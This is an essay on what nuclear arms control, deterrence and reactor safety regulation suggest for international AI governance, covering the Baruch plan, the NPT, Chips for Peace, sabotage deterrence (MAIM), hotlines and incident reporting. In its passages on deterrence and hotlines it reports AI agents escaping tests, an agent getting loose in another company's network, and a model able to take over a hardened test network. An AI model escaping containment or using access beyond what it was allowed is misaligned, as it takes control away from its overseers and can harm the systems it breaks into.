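In March 1946 consultants led by Robert Oppenheimer drew up a plan for the US State Department. They thought inspections alone could not control atomic energy. They proposed that a United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, should own every uranium mine, refinery and plant that could contribute to a bomb, and supply governments with fuel for power stations.

Zaidi and Dafoe describe how the drafters prepared for the authority's collapse. The authority would spread its plants across many countries, so that no government would gain a large advantage if each seized the plants on its own soil. The plan also relied on "denaturing" fuel so that nobody could make a bomb from it, which the drafters wrongly believed was possible.

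President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan, and Baruch changed it. On 14 June, Baruch told the UN's atomic energy commission that it faced a choice "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). In his version, private companies would keep the mines. Violators would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and no state could veto the punishment at the UN. The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources and end with the United States giving up its bombs.

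Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, though only the United States had any. Each government would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. In December ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto.

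The order of the steps mattered so much because whoever went first took the risk. Suppose a state gains *G* if it goes first and the other side follows, and loses *L* if the other side doesn't. Going first makes sense only if the chance that the other side follows is greater than

*L* ÷ (*G* + *L*).

In an invented example, each side would gain 100 from a completed deal. If the Soviet Union would lose 50 by revealing its uranium and then being betrayed, it needs to be at least 33 percent sure that the Americans will keep their side. If the United States would lose 400 by giving up its bombs and then being betrayed, it needs to be at least 80 percent sure of the Soviets. Dividing the deal into ten equal exchanges wouldn't change those percentages, but a single betrayal would do only a tenth of the damage. But some steps are hard to divide, and the Soviet Union couldn't take back a map of its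 uranium mines after sharing it.

Henry Wallace, the US secretary of commerce, saw the problem at the time. He said the Soviet Union had only two cards, because the United States did not know about its research or its uranium, and that Baruch wanted to see both cards before deciding whether to continue the game.

Inspections raised a similar difficulty. Checks thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown American bombers where to strike.

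Neither the American nor the Soviet government wanted a deal very much. Many American officials thought they needed the bomb to defend Europe with a smaller army, and expected to keep their monopoly on it for many years. In 1948 Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb the next year. Stalin had been fully committed to building a bomb since August 1945, and Gromyko said four decades later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up.

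Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan, although very different circumstances, such as equal military strength, might have. Their conclusion is convincing, even though historians know much less about Soviet than American thinking. Some Americans then wanted to impose the plan by force. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum under which the United States would drop atomic bombs on Soviet atomic facilities unless Moscow accepted the plan.

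### Atoms for Peace

By December 1953 the Soviet Union and Britain both had the bomb. The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025) quotes President Eisenhower's admission to the UN that "the fearful engines of atomic might are not ours alone". Under his proposal, Atoms for Peace, governments with nuclear material would give some to an international agency, which would supply it to other countries for electricity, medicine and farming. Those countries would promise to use it peacefully, but the proposal did not limit existing weapons. The United States would gain customers, goodwill and some influence over how the recipients' nuclear industries grew.

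This proposal led to the IAEA, but the agency's pool of material stayed small because suppliers preferred to deal directly with customers. Its design still reflects a compromise over power. Countries with advanced nuclear technology get 13 of the 35 seats on its board, and the full membership elects the other 22 (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). The board can report violators to the UN Security Council but can't punish them itself. Baruch wanted to abolish the veto, but any of the council's five permanent members can still use it to protect itself or its allies from sanctions.

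Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, treat Atoms for Peace as a warning because some of the technology it shared and the people it trained ended up in weapons programmes. India is the clearest example. The plutonium for its 1974 test came from a Canadian reactor that used American heavy water, and many of its nuclear scientists had trained at American laboratories. But refusing to help would not have stopped every country, because France built Israel's reactor at Dimona without international inspection. Atoms for Peace made it easier to build a bomb, and it also got many governments used to admitting inspectors.

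### Why the NPT became possible

The NPT's grand bargain let states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 keep their weapons. In return, they promised to share peaceful nuclear technology, not to pass the weapons on, and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The other members had to accept IAEA safeguards.

Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, as summarised by Hatz, think the treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both saw an advantage in stopping the weapons from spreading further. In 1946, any limit would have restricted the one country that had the bomb. By the mid-1960s, each new nuclear state was an extra danger to both superpowers.

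This is probably the main reason, but not the only one. The superpowers also had to settle a quarrel about West Germany. The United States had proposed a NATO nuclear fleet with crews from several countries, and the Soviet Union feared that this would give Germans a share of control over nuclear weapons. The two sides agreed only after Washington dropped the idea. The superpowers also gave up little under the NPT, since they kept every warhead they had. India refused to join a treaty that it considered discriminatory.

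### Did the NPT work?

Most of the error in Kennedy's forecast of 15 to 25 nuclear states must have causes other than the treaty. The forecast was for the following decade, so comparing it with today's nine nuclear states exaggerates the treaty's success. Ten years after the forecast there were six, including Israel, and the treaty had barely started to work. West Germany and Italy did not ratify it until 1975, Japan until 1976 and Switzerland until 1977.

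The slower spread of nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty is better evidence that the treaty works. Six states built nuclear weapons in the 25 years before it came into force, or about one every four years. In the 56 years since, four more have done so (India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea), or one every fourteen years, although the technology has become easier to master. Other things changed over the same period, so the treaty can't explain all of the slowdown.

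American alliances probably did the most to restrain the countries best able to build a bomb, such as West Germany and Japan. Promises of protection often came with threats. The essay on Minval describes how the United States offered South Korea and Taiwan protection and access to markets, and threatened to end military support if they continued their weapons programmes. Alliances don't explain why Sweden and Switzerland, which were neutral, didn't build a bomb. Cost mattered more in those countries.

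Argentina, Brazil and South Africa all gave up their nuclear weapons programmes before joining the treaty, so domestic change explains their decisions better than the treaty does. South Africa had built six warheads before it gave up its programme.

Air strikes have the weakest record as a lasting solution, given how Iraq responded to the bombing of its reactor. As AI Frontiers notes, the United States and Israel struck Iran's enrichment sites in June 2025, while Iran was still a member of the NPT.

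Nobody can say exactly how much each of these causes contributed, partly because the treaty made American pressure more effective. It gave diplomats something specific to demand and other governments a respectable reason to agree.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty can't stop a state from acquiring nuclear technology as a member and then leaving, as North Korea did. North Korea joined in 1985 and announced in 1993 that it was leaving, after inspectors found discrepancies in its plutonium accounts. Members must give three months' notice, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before the notice ran out. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors. That deal collapsed in 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. In January 2003 North Korea again announced that it was leaving, and claimed that it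 needed to wait only one more day. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

Powerful states break bargains too. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and closer inspection in return for sanctions relief. According to Wasil and colleagues, the United States withdrew in 2018 and restored sanctions while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran complied. Iran then gradually stopped complying. In the 1990s Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory after Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia invaded in 2014 and again in 2022. Any government considering giving up a powerful technology can now look at both cases.

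### The end of New START

The nuclear powers are also doing poorly on their promise to negotiate on disarmament. New START, in force from 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and let each side inspect the other's bases. According to Wasil and colleagues, Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both governments said they would keep to the limits, but neither could send inspectors to check.

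The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two governments had already used, so it ended on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year, but no new treaty replaced it. A Quincy Institute brief argues that nuclear cooperation has collapsed in recent years, partly because three great powers now compete instead of two, even though cooperation still benefits all three. If so, a shared interest is not enough to sustain an agreement once the parties are on opposite sides of a war.

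### Three bargains for AI

Several proposals for AI adapt these nuclear bargains. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) borrows from Eisenhower and the NPT. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager propose an "NPT+", which would limit how many states have advanced AI, set rules for its use and share its benefits. They also revive the 1946 idea of international control, which for AI would mean an international body running the most advanced systems.

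| Proposal | Who would gain | Who would be shut out | Why states might join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace | The United States and its allies, which would keep their lead, and poorer members, which would get help | Non-members, perhaps including China | Access to advanced chips, cloud computing and subsidised models |
| NPT+ | States that already have advanced AI | States that want to build their own | Shared benefits, and limits on how the leading states use AI |
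| International control | States that can't lead on their own | Companies and governments with their own frontier projects | Fear of a rival's lead, or of losing control of AI |

Members of Chips for Peace would commit to regulating dangerous frontier models at home, sharing the benefits of safe ones, and jointly keeping chips and cloud computing from states outside the agreement. An international body would write standards and check compliance, but each government would pass its own laws. The threat of exclusion is serious because, as O'Keefe notes, the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain. Minval describes a similar idea from Haydn Belfield of Google DeepMind, under which only states with good enough regulation could have powerful chips.

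The offer has become less attractive since 2024, because the best Chinese open-weight model is now only about three months behind the best closed ones. Suppose access to the best American models is worth $10 billion a year to a country, and a free Chinese model is worth $8 billion. Membership then adds only $2 billion. If the safety rules cost the country $3 billion, it should stay out. Exclusion would still hurt, because the country needs chips to run the Chinese model, but it would hurt less each year if China learns to make competitive chips. O'Keefe foresaw this and wrote that the scheme would be seriously weaker if China succeeded and remained outside.

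O'Keefe also worries about members that collect chips and model weights and then leave, as North Korea left the NPT. Unlike a reactor supplier, an AI supplier can partly address this by having members use the model on its own computers, where it can cut off anyone who breaks the agreement. But a government that remembers the US withdrawal from the Iran deal may not want its hospitals and tax offices to depend on a service that Washington can switch off.

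The NPT+ would need a line between the states that may have advanced AI and those that may not. The NPT's line was easy to apply, because a nuclear explosion is hard to dispute. For AI, the United States and China would obviously qualify, but France, Britain and the United Arab Emirates could each make a case. Hatz points out that clubs of advanced states may deepen global inequality, a common complaint about the NPT. Rules on use would also be hard to enforce, because outsiders can't see what a government does with a model on its own networks.

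International control of AI would bring back Baruch's problem of who goes first. Either American companies would have to hand over their lead before they knew whether China had closed its secret projects, or China would have to open its data centres before the Americans gave up anything. The 1946 idea of spreading plants among many countries would also work differently for AI, because if the arrangement collapsed and every host seized its data centre, each would have a complete copy of the same model. No host would be ahead, but a dangerous system that had one owner would now have several.

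### Should the United States want a treaty?

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) compares the AI race with the nuclear competition around 1960 and calls for a new détente based on AI arms control. Dodge and Hochberg think any such treaty would be a disaster for the United States. They argue that courts would make American companies obey it, while the Chinese government would let its companies cheat. They also see China as behind in chips and frontier models, so they think it would gain from slowing everyone down. They recommend denying China chips, software and skilled people for as long as possible.

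Their concern about cheating is reasonable, since the Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention on a huge scale. But it applies mainly to promises that nobody can check, and governments could check some promises about large data centres. Their alternative also has a time limit. In a section that they say the AI model Claude largely wrote, they cite estimates that American control over key inputs will last another five to ten years. If those estimates are right, the United States will have less to offer or withhold later. Officials in 1946 also expected a long nuclear monopoly, but it ended about three years later.

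### Where talks stood in late 2026

The American position on talks has changed quickly. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety. In September 2026 President Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that officials also discussed AI during trade consultations that month.

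Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying on 10 November that the United States and China expect to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He used the word "superintelligence", which is now the White House's preferred term for AI in general. Trump and Xi were due to discuss the incident channel again at a summit of Pacific economies on 18 and 19 November.

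The channel could be useful even if it leads to nothing else. Christopher LaRoche points out that if AI agents broke into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would convince the other that the attack was not deliberate. How much the channel would help depends largely on details such as what counts as an incident and who answers the call. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after messages had taken hours to get through during the Cuban missile crisis, and finished the NPT five years later. But the hotline itself did not limit any weapons. The Straits Times quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution as saying that an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

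In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, also proposed a wider organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which would promote shared technology and common rules. Dodge and Hochberg see it as a way for Beijing to write the rules and speed up the flow of technology to itself and its allies. Those motives are plausible, but the United States had similar ones for Atoms for Peace. For a poorer country, the Chinese offer would compete directly with something like Chips for Peace, and it may come with fewer conditions.

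The United Nations has created forums for discussing AI but no controls on it. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which was due to meet in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can bind a government or inspect a company. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally.

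### What kind of AI bargain could work?

On the four-step test, the NPT deserves credit for slowing the spread of nuclear weapons, though not for the whole gap between Kennedy's forecast and the number of nuclear-armed states today. The treaty relied on three conditions: the two strongest states both wanted to stop others from getting the bomb, they gave up little themselves, and suppliers could withhold the material everyone else needed.

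AI only partly meets the conditions for a nuclear-style treaty. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) suggests that an international structure like the nuclear one may suit AI that is very dangerous, expensive to acquire and dependent on physical assets that governments can monitor. This describes the largest training projects but not a model that anyone can download. The United States and China share some dangers, such as terrorists with biological weapons and AI agents out of control. But China would give up a lot under an AI version of the NPT, because its companies win users around the world by publishing their models.

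As a substitute, the two governments could make a narrower agreement that their companies will not publish the weights of models that give serious help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks. An open release is visible to everyone, unlike a secret training run, so this agreement would need no inspectors in data centres. Both sides would have to accept the same tests for deciding which models are too dangerous, and the planned exchange of testing methods could be a start. The agreement would not cover stolen weights or what each government does with its own models. China would also want something in return, most obviously easier access to American chips, and the United States would then have to decide whether fewer dangerous open models are worth a stronger Chinese AI industry.

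## Deterrence and the threat to sabotage AI projects

Countries that can't agree on a treaty may still restrain each other with threats. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each expected the other to answer a nuclear attack with an equally destructive one. Since 2025, some strategists have proposed a different threat for AI: if one country tries to gain decisive superiority, its rivals will sabotage the project.

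### Why nuclear retaliation deters

Under mutual assured destruction, each side can destroy the other even after a surprise attack, so neither gains by attacking. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list seven conditions behind this. Four matter most here:

- Enough nuclear forces survive a first strike to hit back.
- The trigger is visible, because radar and satellites can detect missiles in flight.
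- The victim can tell who attacked.
- The threat is credible, so the attacker believes that the victim would retaliate and that the missiles would get through.

Submarines do much to meet the first condition. Suppose a country has ten at sea, and an attacker has an 80 percent chance of sinking each one. If those chances are independent, the attacker has about an 11 percent chance (0.8¹⁰) of sinking all ten. At 95 percent per submarine, the chance of sinking all ten rises to about 60 percent.

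AI could help an attacker find submarines from faint wakes or temperature changes in the water. But according to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, AI also helps the side that is hiding, for example by running underwater drones that imitate submarines, and any decisive advantage is likely to be brief and hard to measure. Even a mistaken fear of losing the ability to strike back could be dangerous, because countries would take big risks to keep that ability, according to Lawfare.

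Threats of nuclear retaliation are hard to make credible because retaliating can't bring back a destroyed city. The strategist Thomas Schelling argued that a threat can still work if it leaves something to chance. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, recalls Schelling's image of two enemies in a room full of gasoline, each holding matches. Neither can credibly threaten to burn himself to death, but either can act in ways that make an accidental fire more likely.

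### When restraint is stable

Game theorists use payoff tables to study such standoffs. In the table below, countries A and B each choose whether to hold back or race, and the numbers show how good each result is for A. B's payoffs mirror A's. The stag hunt figures come from Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*.

| A's choice | B's choice | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
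|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Race | Hold back | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Hold back | Race | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Race | Race | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by racing whatever B does, and so does B, so both race and each gets 1 instead of the 3 it would get if both held back. In chicken, the worst result is for both to race, so A should hold back if it is sure that B will race, which gives an advantage to whichever country seems more reckless. In the stag hunt, A's best choice is to do the same as B, and mutual restraint is stable once both countries expect it.

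Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, work out when the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can replace people at most or all mental tasks of economic or military importance. Let *A* be the value of getting there first, *B* the value of coming second, and *x* the chance that a careful country beats a racing one. If either country races, both bear an expected cost *c* from accidents, misuse or war. Racing is the better choice whatever the rival does if

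(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 20 percent. The left side is then 0.3 × 80 = 24, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if *c* is 10 and a stag hunt if *c* is 40.

The model never produces a game of chicken, because it assumes that one racing country creates as much danger as two. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may be wrong. If everyone loses 10 when one country races and 50 when two do, a country that joins its rival's race gains 24 but loses another 40. It should therefore hold back, which makes the game chicken.

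In another version of the model, restraint gets harder as AGI gets closer. Each country picks a policy that lasts until AGI arrives and earns smaller returns along the way. In the prisoner's dilemma above, with a 10 percent chance of AGI arriving each round, mutual restraint is stable if careful development earns at least 1.6 more per round than racing alone would. With a 50 percent chance, it has to earn 14 more.

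Restraint is most stable when both countries fear a shared disaster more than they want to win, each knows the other feels the same, and each can detect cheating. The option of sabotage makes restraint less stable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China. In the model, cooperation produces the most economic growth, but both countries choose sabotage when they play only a single round.

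### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that this urge to sabotage could keep the peace. In their view, a country with the only superintelligence could dominate every other country, or could lose control of the system and endanger everyone. Rivals would disable the project rather than accept either risk, and because every government would know this, none would try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

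A rival might begin the sabotage by secretly corrupting a training run, then move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres or power plants. The suggested trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without human researchers.

MAIM is both a forecast and a recommendation. Hendrycks and colleagues expect governments to threaten sabotage anyway, and want to make those threats less dangerous. Under their proposal, governments would discuss which projects they consider intolerable, build data centres far from cities, allow inspections and avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals panic.

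### Acting before an attack

The biggest difference from nuclear deterrence is timing. Mazarr says in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM "inverts" the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to gain from a first strike. A government with hidden submarines can wait when it gets an unclear warning, but one that plans to stop a rival's superintelligence may lose its chance if it waits.

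Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM was never meant to work by retaliation, and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. MAIM also doesn't require anyone to identify the attacker, because a sabotaged project is a loss no matter who sabotaged it. This answers the attribution objection well but doesn't remove the time pressure.

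A simple calculation shows why that matters. Let *q* be the chance that a rival is about to achieve domination, *s* the chance that sabotage would prevent it, *D* the loss from being dominated and *W* the expected cost of the sabotage, including the risk of war. Sabotage makes sense if

*q* × *s* × *D* > *W*.

Suppose *D* is 100 and *W* is 30. If sabotage always works, a government should act once it is more than 30 percent sure the threat is real, even though it will often be wrong. If sabotage works half the time, it should wait until it is 60 percent sure. If sabotage works less than 30 percent of the time, it should never act, and the rival has little to fear. More reliable sabotage makes the threat of sabotage more credible, but it also justifies acting on weaker evidence.

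That evidence will often be poor. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) warns that American spies might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and mistake it for a rush to build superintelligence. They could also miss a better algorithm. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model built relatively cheaply. In 1949, by contrast, American aircraft detected the first Soviet atomic test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters. Spying also looks hostile, because an agent who can monitor a laboratory can probably steal from it.

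Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade countries to accept them. In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that this is circular, because a government needs inspections to know when to threaten sabotage but has to threaten sabotage to get them.

### A vague trigger and a repairable target

A missile launch is a distinct event, but AI takes over research gradually. A country could automate a little more each month and never give its rivals an obvious moment to act. Abecassis adds that once research is fully automated, there may be too little time left to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most forecasts leave months or years to respond, and that a vague red line can still deter. For example, American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure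 could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive.

Wildeford and Delaney use the same American threat as an argument against MAIM, because a vague threat can deter saboteurs as well as the people they want to sabotage. If a cyberattack on an American AI project might lead to nuclear war, Chinese leaders may prefer to put up with the project.

It is also unclear how much sabotage would achieve. Abecassis says Stuxnet, a computer worm built to destroy Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have hit. An AI developer can restart from a saved copy of the model's weights or move to another data centre. In the war games Abecassis has seen, China and the United States often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed the work but never stopped it. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues think neither country could hit the hundreds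 of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that a delay still has some value, and that a country that spends money on protection has less for research. They are right, but a delay is a weak deterrent if the prize is world domination. To make the threat strong enough, a government would have to threaten things other than AI projects, which is much closer to threatening war.

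In December 2025 Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, put rough numbers on the argument. He gave a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he thought it 60 percent likely that Chinese sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months, and 60 percent likely that the United States would then back down:

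0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25 percent.

By his own guesses, then, MAIM would probably not work as its supporters expect.

### What changed in 2026

The motive for sabotage is stronger than it was in 2025. Kluth writes that AI agents have begun to build the next generation of models, which is close to the trigger that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed. Faster research also makes a short lead more valuable. If progress doubles in speed, a three-month lead is worth as much as a six-month lead used to be. But even if Delaney's first figure rose from 70 to 90 percent, his total would reach only 32 percent.

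Sabotage by cyberattack probably takes less skill than before, since GPT-6.2 Astra can take over AISI's hardened test network. But laboratories can use similar models to find and fix their own weaknesses. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if laboratories become very hard to hack, only the threat of missiles would remain, and that would be dangerously unstable.

Accidents now seriously complicate deterrence. If an American AI agent got loose in a Chinese laboratory's network, as an OpenAI agent did in Hugging Face's, Chinese officials could easily mistake it for the start of a sabotage campaign.

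AI progress in 2026 supports the forecast that governments will be tempted to sabotage each other's AI projects, but it weakens the case that this temptation will keep them at peace.

### A substitute for the second strike

By the four-step test, nuclear deterrence probably helped prevent a war between the superpowers, though luck helped too. Deterrence relied on each side's ability to absorb an attack and then strike back. MAIM doesn't meet that condition, because it requires governments to act before anyone has attacked.

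A better substitute would make it safe to wait again, since a country that expects to survive whatever its rival builds has less reason to strike first. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each watches the other closely, keeps up in AI and makes its society harder to disrupt. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasises resilience and defences against AI-enabled weapons.

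*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) suggests that the United States could also show that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. This would help a little, but Delaney doubts any promise could bind a country that later became too strong for others to punish.

Mazarr would hide, scatter and defend data centres, whereas Hendrycks would keep them visible and vulnerable. Hiding them would make it much harder to verify any limit on training. A reasonable compromise is to defend data centres and keep backups, but declare where the large centres are.

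### Is AI competition an arms race?

In an arms race, rivals build up weapons in response to each other, and each side's gains make the other less safe. Most AI competition isn't like this. If a Chinese hospital uses AI to detect cancer earlier, Americans are no less safe and can copy the method. Abraham and colleagues also describe several overlapping races among companies, researchers and states.

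There may also be no point at which one country wins. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* compares the competition to a marathon in which countries spread AI through their economies. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, would judge countries by their net benefit, the gains from AI minus the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption. By that measure, a country that gains $400 billion and loses $50 billion is ahead of one that gains $500 billion and loses $200 billion.

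Word choice can affect policy, because officials who believe they are in a prisoner's dilemma will race. According to Mazarr, most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

The term "arms race" fits military AI much better than commercial AI. Armed forces buy drones, targeting software and cyber weapons partly because their rivals have them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) notes that the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 treats AI adoption as a race. Paul Scharre argued in 2021 that even military AI didn't qualify as an arms race, because countries spent too little on it. But cheap weapons can also frighten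 a rival into responding. The boundary between military and commercial AI is also blurred, since armed forces use many of the same models as businesses.

### Hotlines and incident reports

The speed that helps in battle is often dangerous in a crisis. One participant at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting pointed out that slow, human diplomacy gives leaders time to calm down. Hotlines let them use that time to explain their intentions. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the ship were only going to investigate.

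In 1971 the two governments also agreed to tell each other at once about any accident that might cause a nuclear explosion. A notice works only if it reaches the right people. Norway told Russia in advance about a research rocket it launched in January 1995, but the Russian radar crews never got the message and reported a possible missile.

On the four-step test, hotlines and incident reports transfer to AI fairly well. They have prevented some misunderstandings, though nobody can say how many wars. They need no scarce material and no agreement about who may have advanced AI. They do rely on three conditions:

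- Someone has to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.
- The sender has to know what happened. A government usually knows what its own missiles are doing, but it may not know that a company's AI agent has escaped from a test. It would need companies to report such incidents within hours.
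- The receiver has to believe the message. The first hotline used teleprinters instead of telephones to avoid misunderstandings, and digitally signed text would also protect against cloned voices.

The Federation of American Scientists also mentions CATALINK, a proposed network that would let leaders exchange messages when ordinary communications fail. If an AI agent escaped, a useful message would include when it escaped, what its task was, and how to recognise and stop it. The victim could then check this account against its own records.

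If the United States reserved the right to secretly damage Chinese AI projects, Chinese officials would have good reason to doubt any American report of an accident. A promise not to attack AI projects, as Mazarr proposes, would make honest reports easier to believe, especially if both governments let technical experts examine the evidence together.

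## Reactor licensing, accident reporting and liability

A government can warn a rival about an escaped AI agent only if its own companies report the escape. Nuclear power companies have had to report accidents for decades. They also have to prove that a reactor is safe before they start it, and insure the public against the damage it could do.

### How a company gets permission to run a reactor

An American company may not run a reactor until it has convinced the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that the reactor is safe. The NRC can refuse a licence without proving that the reactor is dangerous. A licence also sets conditions, such as operating limits and regular equipment tests.

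A reactor's design must include several barriers between the radioactive material and the public. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Reactor Risk* lists three: sealed metal tubes around the fuel, a steel vessel about nine inches to a foot thick, and a containment building of steel and reinforced concrete. At Three Mile Island in 1979, about half the core melted, but the containment building held and little radiation escaped. The reactor at Chernobyl had no containment building.

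Barriers and backup systems can fail together, so engineers estimate how often that would happen. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* describes the method. Engineers start with an event that could damage the core, such as a burst pipe, and estimate how often it occurs. They use an event tree to set out what could follow, depending on which safety systems work, and a fault tree to show which combinations of failures would disable one of those systems.

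Suppose, with invented figures, that a plant loses power from the grid once every 20 years and then needs one of two diesel generators to keep its cooling pumps running. Each generator fails 2 percent of the time, so if the failures are independent, both fail 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04 percent of the time. A flood or a bad batch of fuel might also stop both at once, say 0.2 percent of the time. Either route leaves the plant without power, so the fault tree adds them to get 0.24 percent. If engineers then fail to restore power in time in one case out of five, this sequence damages the core

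0.05 × 0.0024 × 0.2 = 0.000024 times a year,

or about once in 42,000 years. Without the shared cause, it would be once in 250,000 years. A third generator in the same basement would reduce the risk by only about a sixth, because the same flood would stop it too. At Fukushima, the tsunami disabled nearly all the emergency generators.

A full assessment adds up many such sequences. What is Nuclear's *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment* gives the NRC's target as less than one core damage event per 10,000 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year is a reactor-year). The world has about 440 reactors. If each only just met the target, there would be

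440 ÷ 10,000 = 0.044 events a year,

or one every 23 years.

The real rate is uncertain. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) reports that assessments of American plants average about 0.5 events per 10,000 reactor-years. Estimates from the worldwide accident record range from 1 to 20. Siu and colleagues, who wrote for the NRC, object that the worldwide figures treat all reactors as identical and ignore decades of improvements. Their objection is fair, but assessments have also missed important dangers. Engineers modelled fires in detail only after a serious one at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975. A French study later found that a reactor can sometimes be about as dangerous during a shutdown as at full power.

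These assessments are probably more useful for finding weak points than for predicting the next accident. In 1988, for example, they led the NRC to require every plant to be able to survive a complete loss of power for a set time.

### What changed after Three Mile Island

In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was at low power, and they found the problem in about twenty minutes. Nobody gave other plants a clear warning, and eighteen months later the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, where the operators made the same mistake for more than two hours.

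The heads of the power companies responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* says happened before the president's commission on the accident had published its final report. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) describes how INPO staff and engineers borrowed from other plants inspect each plant, score it and check that managers fix the problems found. Companies also tell one another about breakdowns and mistakes. The inspection reports stay confidential, which makes it easier for staff to be frank.

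Competitors cooperated because another accident anywhere would have hurt them all. Jack Devanney, a harsh critic of the NRC, adds that the companies realised they were in effect insuring one another. A plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance. INPO can also embarrass managers. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) cites a case in which a company ignored INPO's warnings, INPO took them to the company's board and the NRC, and the two top executives lost their jobs.

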